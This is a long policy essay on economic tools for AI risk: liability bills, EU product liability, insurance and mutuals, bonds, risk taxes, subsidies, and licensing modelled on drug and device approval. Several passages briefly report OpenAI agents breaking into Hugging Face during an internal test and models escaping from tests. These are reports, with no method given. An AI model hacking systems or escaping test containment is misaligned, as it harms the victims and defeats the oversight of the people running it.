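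The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy is essentially a negligence rule for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would also cover businesses that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, and would let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop them. Murphy says that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison deters people whose company could never pay the damages, so it reduces some risks that financial liability cannot. It may also discourage careful engineers from testing for dangerous abilities, since testing is how a developer learns that its agent can hack.

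FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary stresses that the bill prescribes no particular steps in development, which makes it market-compatible almost by definition. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would limit developers' liability when licensed professionals such as doctors use their tools. That makes some sense on Coasean grounds where the doctor is better placed to catch a mistake.

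Any of these bills that does not pass by early January will lapse with the present Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they are preparing bills on company liability as well as testing. President Trump could still veto them, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Liability may still have better prospects than licensing, because Hawley wants it and Trump's Treasury secretary has praised it.

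### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if the company refuses, and they can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules address much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence that is inaccessible outside companies.

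The directive stops short of full strict liability. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a court still has to decide how safe a model should have been. In most countries a company also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive therefore gives developers little reason to look for dangers that nobody yet knows how to find, a precaution that full strict liability would reward.

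Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, damage to their property, and lost data. It excludes property and data that people use only for their work. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a European company in the same way, that company would have had to rely on national negligence law instead.

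## Insurance, bonds, taxes and subsidies

Courts award damages after the harm, when the developer may no longer have the money to pay them. Insurance premiums, bonds and taxes make the developer pay for the risk beforehand, and subsidies reward it for reducing the risk. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion accident, which no developer could pay for, a developer that spends the efficient $691 million on safety leaves expected harm of $100 million. Any frontier developer could pay a charge of that size.

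A charge for risk is difficult to set because someone has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong. The charge also has to fall when the developer takes more care, because otherwise it adds to the developer's costs without rewarding safety.

### How an insurer changes conduct

Insurance by itself makes people less careful, an effect called moral hazard. Suppose an insurer offered the developer in the basic example full cover for the $50 billion accident at a flat $100 million, which equals the expected claims if the developer spends $230 million on safety. Once covered, the developer would spend nothing on safety, and expected claims would rise to $1 billion.

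An insurer that wants to stay in business therefore inspects its customers, charges careless ones more, makes all customers pay the first part of any loss and excludes some risks. If the insurer could see exactly what the developer's precautions achieved, it would set the premium at $1 billion with no precautions and $100 million with efficient ones, and the developer would spend the $230 million on precautions.

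Insurers have encouraged safety in some industries. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Car insurers pay for crash tests, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that they keep the ratings honest because they lose money when the ratings are wrong. The article recommends compulsory liability insurance for AI developers for the same reason. But car insurers can check their ratings against a huge number of claims every year, while an insurer of catastrophic AI risk might go decades without a claim.

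### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections and pricing reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when that is likely. There has to be a problem for the insurer to correct, such as a company that cannot pay for its accidents, a race that crowds out safety work, or founders who are too optimistic about rare disasters. The insurer also needs a reason to make the effort. One very large policy can justify detailed safety audits, whereas small customers get standard terms and little attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, tend to do best.

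Trout collects mixed evidence on whether insurance reduces harm. American drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information, which lowers claims without making anyone safer. Trout expects less of this under strict liability.

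Trout used to treat judgment-proof developers, those unable to pay the damages they owe, as the main reason for compulsory insurance, but now doubts that the largest developers are judgment-proof for any amount an insurer could cover. Insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay themselves. At their early 2025 valuations of about $300 billion and $60 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Anthropic's revenue has since reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, which is further reason to doubt that the largest developers are judgment-proof.

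The worked example of the $5 trillion accident gives a similar result. If each developer must buy $20 billion of cover at a premium that exactly reflects its precautions, a developer with $800 billion of assets raises its safety spending from $508 million to $510 million, while one with $5 billion of assets raises it from nothing to $161 million.

Trout still wants compulsory insurance for the leading developers, because of the race and the other distortions. An insurer that insists on more testing does not lose customers to a faster rival. A premium makes managers pay this year for a disaster that may never happen while they are in charge. A single insurer for the whole industry could also fund safety research that no developer would fund alone, because the research would reduce claims from all of them.

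Trout expects little from a broad insurance requirement with limits of about $100 million per policy, which would mostly cover small accidents. Trout prefers a rule that applies only to catastrophes and only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The rule would also ban captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a developer that insures itself gets no outside check.

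Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6–10% of the coverage limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of cover. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If good safety work halved the premium, the developer would save $100 million a year, which is little compared with the value of a lead in AI. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and the same may be true of a $200 million premium. The proposal therefore depends more on the insurer's inspections and research than on the price of the insurance.

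Insurance also works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Trout concedes that insurers have more trouble reducing losses from misuse, so the risk that a third party will use a model to build a weapon remains.

### Exclusions for AI

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies by April 2026. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American among the insurers that requested exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has published exclusions that any insurer can adopt.

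Insurers can bear one large loss more easily than many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But if a fault in one popular model cost 10,000 businesses $5 million each, the claims would come to $50 billion.

A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The article also quotes the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, as saying that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

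CSIS worries mainly that businesses will stop using AI they cannot insure. The effect on safety is less clear. Without insurance, developers have no moral hazard, and businesses may choose models more carefully. But a blanket exclusion applies no matter how careful a company is, so no company gets a lower premium for better safeguards, and no outsider has money at stake in whether the safeguards work.

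### Mutuals and pooled liability

If ordinary insurers won't sell the cover, developers could insure one another, as Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist co-founded the AI insurer that employs Trout, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

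Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer and share every claim equally. A member that causes a $10 billion loss pays only $2 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. The other four pay the remaining $8 billion, which gives them a strong reason to inspect it. Dues that rise with each member's risk would restore some of the lost incentive, if the members could agree on how to measure that risk.

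An ordoliberal would be wary of competitors that set standards together, because they could make the standards too expensive for a newcomer to meet. The competitors could also set the standards too low. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does. Trout points out that a monopoly insurer would then have little interest in research that raised the standard for all its customers. Strict liability avoids this problem.

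The American nuclear industry has pooled its liability for decades under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage above that limit.

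The insurer that covers nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers to inspect them and bases premiums partly on what the engineers find. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade each plant. Owners have a reason to care about those grades because they share accident costs through a pool, and also because the federal regulator can close plants. Nobody has separated the two effects.

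The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy, and economists disagree widely about its size. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules of 1988. In a 1998 comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation to about $2.3 million. Estimates for a well-studied technology differ by a factor of ten, so a fair price for a similar cap in AI will be very hard to find.

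Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would adapt the nuclear scheme by combining compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. All of these would make more money available to victims. A federal guarantee improves safety only if the government charges careless developers more for it. Otherwise, taxpayers bear part of the cost of the harm.

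*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers, rather than taxpayers, would pay the rest. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each developer's share, much as federal deposit insurance charges riskier banks more. In the simplest version, the others would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so that developer would still have as much to lose as before.

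If five developers worth $800 billion each covered one another's damages, the victims of a $5 trillion accident would receive $4 trillion instead of $800 billion. But the developer that caused the accident could still lose only its own $800 billion, so left to itself it would spend $508 million on safety, the same as before. Only the other four could get it to spend more. If they could make it act as though the whole $4 trillion were its own, it would spend $668 million, close to the efficient $691 million.

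Friedman thinks developers would try to make each other safer through safety agreements, audits and shared tools. Shared tools seem the most likely, since a developer that gave away a good safety method would pay less for other developers' accidents. But developers have little power over a rival that refuses to cooperate. The formula also measures size better than care, so a large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one. A rule that could bankrupt a careful developer for a competitor's mistake is hard to reconcile with Eucken's liability principle.

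### Bonds

A bond is money that a company puts up in advance and loses if it fails to meet its obligations. Usually the company pays an annual fee to a surety, a financial firm that guarantees the sum and can demand repayment from the company afterwards. The surety therefore has a reason to turn away companies that look likely to go bankrupt without repaying it.

The best evidence on bonds comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019), which studies oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers have to plug their old wells, which can otherwise contaminate groundwater. A small company could avoid the expense by going bankrupt, leaving the state to plug the wells. In the early 2000s Texas began to require bonds from producers that had been able to operate without them. A company could cover all its wells with one bond, which ranged from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000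 for 100 or more.

About 6% of producers, mainly small companies, left the market immediately. Those that left were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining producers cut their oil production by about 5% on average. Environmental results, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

Many of the companies that the bonds drove out of the market had probably survived by leaving their costs to the state, so their exit should worry ordoliberals less than such exits usually do. The bonds made them pay what better-financed competitors were already paying. This also fits the insurance calculation, in which compulsory cover changed the behaviour of the developer with few assets but hardly affected the rich one.

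A bond for a frontier developer would need to be far larger than the bonds Texas required for wells. If the developer had to set aside $20 billion in cash, and could have earned 5% more by investing it in the business, the bond would cost it $1 billion a year however careful it was. This could keep out a careful newcomer. The right amount would also be harder to set, because Texas knew roughly what it costs to plug a well and nobody knows what an AI accident would cost. Bonds would probably work better for smaller companies that run AI agents in risky settings, where the likely damage is easier to estimate and the company might disappear after an accident.

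### Taxes on risk

A tax on risk works even if no insurer will sell cover and no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A charge equal to the expected harm leads the developer to spend the efficient $230 million on safety, as Pigou's tax does in the basic example. If the developer bears none of the harm itself, it also pays $100 million in tax.

If the regulator estimates only half the true risk, the charge is half what it should be at every level of spending. The developer then spends $161 million on safety, as it would if it bore half the harm, and the total cost rises from $330 million to $361 million. If the regulator estimates twice the true risk, the developer spends $300 million and the total cost is $350 million. In this example, overestimating the risk costs slightly less than underestimating it, though too high a charge could also stop a worthwhile project.

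The regulator is more likely to underestimate the risk than overestimate it, because developers have a reason to hide alarming test results that would raise their tax. A tax on risk therefore needs inspections, or at least heavy penalties for hiding results. Trout has suggested that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums for disasters that private insurers won't cover. Those premiums would effectively be a tax on risk, and the government would need the same information to set them.

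### Prices or quantities

Instead of taxing a risky activity, a government can limit how much of it takes place. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when each is better. The government has to set the tax or limit before it knows how valuable the activity will be to companies. If it misjudges that value, a tax leads to more or less of the activity than it expected, while a limit costs companies more or less profit than it expected.

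Suppose a regulator wants developers to use 10 units of computing power a year for training, and expects a tax of $1 billion per unit to achieve this. AI then turns out to be more profitable than expected, and developers buy 14 units. The extra four are worth $4.8 billion to them. If every unit causes $1 billion of expected harm, the extra harm is $4 billion, so the tax leaves society $0.8 billion better off than a fixed limit of 10 units. If the harm from one more unit instead rises steeply, from $1 billion at the tenth unit to $5 billion at the fourteenth, the extra harm is $12 billion, and the tax leaves society $7.2 billion worse off than the limit.

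Weitzman's rule gives the average advantage of a tax over a limit as

σ² × (*c* − *h*) / (2*c*²),

where *c* is how fast the value of another unit falls as companies use more, *h* is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the surprise about value. In the example, σ is 0.4, *c* is 0.1, and *h* is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The tax is better when *h* is smaller than *c*, and the limit is better when *h* is larger.

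The case for limits on AI, rather than a tax, is stronger if the danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability. But if each additional chatbot adds about the same small amount of fraud, a tax is better, because a mistake about the number of chatbots does little damage.

Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself favour a tax or a limit, since a regulator who misjudges the harm will set either one wrongly. But it matters if harm and profit rise together, which is quite likely in AI because a model that is more capable than expected may be both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers would then expand under a tax just when they should hold back, which is another reason to prefer a limit.

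### Computing power as a tax base

Computing power is tempting to tax because officials can measure it and frontier training takes place in a few enormous data centres. A tax on computing power would slow all the developers that paid it, so none of them would lose its lead to another, but foreign rivals might not pay.

A tax on computing power would track risk poorly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later and pay an eighth of the tax. A small model trained on data about viruses could also be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

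A tax on computing power doesn't reward care either, as the example of per-unit permits showed, and it can make safety work more expensive. If the tax added 10% to the cost of safety work, a developer that bore all the harm would spend $221 million on safety instead of $230 million. The government could exempt computing power used for safety, but developers would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety research.

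*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens in a race between developers when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer in the model divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals. If the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely only when added resources improve performance faster than safety, and it makes disaster more likely when they improve safety faster. These results were computed for chosen assumptions, and nobody has established which case describes frontier AI.

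### Slowing adoption while people learn

A government can tax the use of AI instead of its training. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful. Some industries cannot easily give it up once they have adopted it, and people learn about the danger over time, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, and usually to speed up as the evidence becomes more reassuring.

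Suppose an AI agent would save a power company $100 million a year. There is a 10% chance that such agents have a serious fault, which will come to light within a year. If the company has already rebuilt its systems around the agent, the fault will cause $2 billion of harm. Waiting a year costs $100 million and avoids $200 million of expected harm, so the company should wait. But if it bears only 10% of the harm, its own expected loss is only $20 million, so it will adopt the agent immediately. A first-year tax of $180 million would make it wait. A call centre that could switch off a faulty agent in an afternoon should pay much less.

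Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax across industries helps but generally isn't enough, because the possible damage varies by industry. They also find that when a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, since a mistake would do more harm.

The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. In the basic model, evidence arrives over time regardless of how many companies use the technology, but much of what developers know about AI failures comes from customers. That suggests keeping taxes low on uses where companies can easily reverse a mistake, such as call centres, so that evidence from those uses is available before power companies have to decide whether to adopt AI.

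### Subsidies for safety

A subsidy makes safety cheaper instead of making harm more expensive. The table shows what a 20% tax credit on safety spending would do in the basic example.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Spending without the credit | Spending with the credit | Cost to the government | Part of that cost for work already planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $230 million | $253 million | $51 million | $46 million |
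| 50% | $161 million | $183 million | $37 million | $32 million |
| 20% | $69 million | $92 million | $18 million | $14 million |
| 10% | $0 | $22 million | $4 million | $0 |
| 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the developer bears half the harm, almost 90% of the government's money pays for work that would have happened anyway. The credit still adds $22 million of spending, which prevents $40 million of expected harm. With the credit, a developer that already bears all the harm spends too much, and one that bears 5% ignores it. The government could reduce the waste by paying only for spending above the developer's past average, much as the main American research credit does. But a developer that had neglected safety would then have a low average and could claim more than one that had always been careful.

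Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal have proposed a tax credit for AI safety research modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised drugs for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies had plenty of money, that the credit changed what they spent it on, and that AI needs the same change. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases followed, but the act also gave each drug seven years of protection from competitors, so the credit was only partly responsible.

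The main practical problem is telling safety work from work that makes a model more capable. Arbel accepts that many safety tests track general capability. He would have auditors check developers' claims, and he doubts that developers would devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research. But they may not need to divert anything, because a method that makes a chatbot both safer and more pleasant to use is already worth paying for, and a developer could honestly claim the subsidy for it.

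A race limits what subsidies can achieve. In the earlier example of a race, each dollar the developer spent on safety also cost it a dollar of profit from lost customers. Even if the developer bore the full cost of any harm, the government would have to pay for all of the developer's safety work to bring safety spending back to $230 million.

Some governments might prefer to help the most careful developer win. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes. A smaller subsidy often reduces the danger if it goes to a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals. If the developer is only somewhat more concerned, the subsidy often increases the danger, partly because rivals respond to the stronger competition. Officials would have trouble telling these two cases apart, and every developer would lobby for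 the subsidy.

Rewarding buyers avoids having to choose a single winner. Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, and preference for safer developers in government purchasing. Foreign developers could qualify too, so the reward would reach companies that American safety rules might not. Customers would also have a reason to care about protections for other people, which they seldom pay for otherwise. But a pass-or-fail certificate gives a developer no reward for spending more on safety once it reaches the required level. Offering several grades of certificate, with a larger credit for each higher grade, would keep some of that incentive.

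## Licences for training runs and approval of releases

Taxes, insurance and subsidies leave a developer free to train and release any model it can afford. A licence requires it to get an official's permission first. A developer would need a training licence before starting a run above a certain size. Release approval would let it train freely but require it to show that the finished model is safe enough to sell, as a drug company must for a new medicine. A company licence would cover the developer itself, much as a bank's licence does, and an official could withdraw it for bad conduct. A government could also let developers go ahead without permission but keep the power to stop a dangerous model, even one already in use. Most of the leading proposals in Congress rely on this power, though it isn't strictly a licence.

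The choice between licensing training runs and approving releases matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal OpenAI test and used an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast notes, so release approval would not have prevented the attack.

### Why act before the harm

A licence can reduce the risk of an accident whose damages no developer could pay. In the example of the $5 trillion accident, a developer with $100 billion of assets spends $300 million on safety under strict liability, which leaves $5 billion of expected harm. A licence that required the efficient level of spending, $691 million, would cut the expected harm to $100 million, however little the developer owned.

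Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. Unlike a bad batch of a drug, model weights cannot be recalled once strangers have copied them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made that case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest early proposal for licensing. Sam Altman and Gary Marcus had already called for a licensing agency at a Senate hearing that May. The paper's many contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted government to collect information from developers, help set safety standards, and enforce those standards through penalties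 or, for the riskiest models, licences.

Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to release a model might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and let outside workers test them, so the line between development and deployment is unclear. A training licence could require good security, a risk assessment before the run and a register of incidents. Similar rules already exist in the United States, where builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can fly them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register with the government and accept inspections.

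The paper reserves licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules can't control, and warns that it might have been excessive for the models of 2023. A neoclassical economist would reach a similar conclusion by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. If a review delays a model worth $200 million a week to its developer and customers by eight weeks, it costs $1.6 billion. If the review cuts the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, it prevents only $50 million of expected harm when the accident would cost $50 billion, but $5 billion when the accident would cost $5 trillion.

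### What a licence does for the next dollar

In the basic example, a developer that bears 10% of the harm spends nothing on safety. If it needs a licence to release the model, can't get one without spending $230 million on safety, and expects to earn $300 million from the model, it will spend the $230 million, even though it still bears only 10% of the harm.

The licence gives the developer no reason to do more safety work than the standard requires. Suppose officials can check only the first $150 million of safety work and set the standard there. The next dollar would prevent $2.23 of expected harm but save the developer only 22 cents, so the developer stops at $150 million. The developer also pays nothing extra for the risk that remains, so a licence, like negligence liability, can allow the release of models whose risks outweigh their benefits.

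Faster approval for safer models would restore some of the incentive. Suppose each $20 million of safety work above the standard brings approval a week earlier, and a week is worth $18 million to the developer. Each extra dollar then earns 90 cents from the earlier release, on top of what it saves in harm, and the developer continues until it has spent $230 million. But if a week were worth more than $20 million, the developer would keep spending until no waiting time was left to cut, even if the last of that work prevented hardly any harm.

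Drug regulation already works a little like this, according to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also make most of their money from new drugs, and a good reputation with the agency can speed up the next approval, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Frontier developers depend on new models in the same way. But a developer that wants to impress officials will favour safety work that those officials can see.

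A uniform standard also doesn't adjust for differences between developers. Suppose officials impose the $230 million requirement on a small developer whose worst accident would cause $5 billion of harm instead of $50 billion. The spending lowers its expected harm from $100 million to $10 million, so society pays $230 million to prevent $90 million of harm. In this example the small developer should spend nothing, because even its first dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. A developer whose worst accident would cause $500 billion of harm should spend about $460 million, so the same standard would be much too lax. Full liability would lead each developer to spend the right amount, if it could pay for the harm it caused, without officials having to tell developers apart.

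### Why drug approval is a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus an official's power to veto the next step. It works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same after approval. Customers and developers can retrain an approved AI model on new data or connect it to new software, and either change may make it more dangerous. An official would have to decide which changes need a new approval.

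Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common enough side effect that researchers have good ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' failure to include a severe enough fall in house prices in their stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis.

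They doubt that officials could see enough of what developers do. Even drug companies, whose trials are hard to hide, often neglect the studies they promise to do after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised. Banking regulators see far more, but in 2022 American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners. Foreign developers are also a problem, because a dangerous model from a country with weak rules could still do harm in the United States.

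Approval is easier for frontier AI in some ways, because there are few developers and they train their models in huge data centres that officials could monitor. Carpenter and Ezell don't claim that approval is impossible, and they point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In 1906 the US government could act only against medicines already on sale. It began to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and it didn't require companies to prove that drugs worked until 1962. But they acknowledge that learning by trial and error is risky if one of the first errors could be a catastrophe.

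Most of these difficulties arise from having to decide about a particular model. A company licence avoids some of them, because an inspector does not need to predict what the next model will do to check whether a developer protects its weights, controls its test environments and investigates warnings. A company licence would have been the more useful kind before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping from tests.

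### Capture, newcomers and thresholds

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. A rule that keeps out newcomers may be worth a fortune to a few established companies while costing each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard for it and few customers notice. One of Stigler's examples was the agency that controlled American airline routes, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

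Licensing is especially vulnerable to this kind of capture, because an official who can grant permission to one company can refuse it to a competitor. The regulator may also come to depend on the companies' expertise. Anderljung and colleagues suggest hiring independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures would help, but a regulator of five or six developers would still have trouble finding experts who had never worked for one of them or hoped to.

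The usual way to protect newcomers is to exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The bill does not fit Stigler's argument, since it would burden Anthropic and spare most newcomers. It could still serve Anthropic's interests, because it would override some state laws and make it hard for the government to stop a model.

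Exempting small companies adds little risk if they can do only a little harm. But if a small developer could cause the $50 billion accident, the exemption would leave $1 billion of expected harm, and that developer would be the least able to pay for the damage. Small developers become more likely to have this capability as powerful models get cheaper to train.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes another fault of thresholds based on training compute, which is that they can miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time and computing power to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less computing power than the limit of 10^26 operations in a bill California was then considering.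 Training compute is also difficult to measure. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. Developers would have a reason to choose definitions that kept them just below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power each year. This spending is a better test than revenue alone, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. It also suits a company licence, and is harder to evade by splitting one training run into several. But a small company that copies or steals a powerful model would escape the rule, because it would spend too little to be covered.

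The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, has a revenue threshold that could exclude new models in the months when people know least about them. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, but only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it at first unless regulators treated successive models as one system.

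### Lighter approval of medical devices

The best evidence on the cost of approval comes from medical devices, which the FDA divides into three classes. Makers of the riskiest devices, in Class III, generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Class II devices usually need only be similar to something already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Makers of Class I devices, such as hospital beds, usually only have to register their factories. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mainly young companies, which had some reason to exaggerate.

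*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140–315%. The number of new companies applying rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 a year for each type of device. *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* (Fiedler) gives an earlier version of the results in absolute numbers. Patents rose by 15 a year from a base of eight, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

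Applications from the companies with the least experience with the regulator rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This supports the worry about newcomers, although it shows only that approval was a greater obstacle for them, not that anyone intended it to be. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

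Lighter approval requirements did not clearly make medical devices less safe. After moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious incidents, though the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. Fiedler calls these results mixed and somewhat noisy. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%.

Rogers attributes that fall to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given makers of Class II devices a defence in court, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had more to lose from a lawsuit than small ones that could go bankrupt. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not detectably change. These comparisons are good evidence that the threat of damages did more for safety than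 the FDA review it replaced.

This evidence does not show that liability could replace approval for frontier AI, because the FDA chose to reclassify devices it already considered fairly safe, and an injured patient usually knows which device caused the injury. Rogers also finds that the age of the technology matters. Serious incidents are roughly estimated not to get worse after a move from Class III to Class II if the device has been in use for at least 30 years, or after a move from Class II to Class I if it has been in use for at least 63. ChatGPT has been available for four years. The findings fit the view that courts can handle the familiar harms of AI, while new and poorly understood dangers need some review in advance.

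Approval also delays the first company to enter a market more than those that follow. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the pioneer of a new type of medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the next company. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Uncertainty about procedure mattered more, and approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% when the FDA clarified what an application should contain. The study also found that the share of companies short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

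For AI, this suggests that officials should publish their requirements before developers need them. The $75 million fee would matter less to a large developer, since it is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic. A seven-month delay would matter a great deal because rivals are so close. If a regulator examined the most capable model for seven months and then approved similar models quickly, the developer of that first model would lose its lead.

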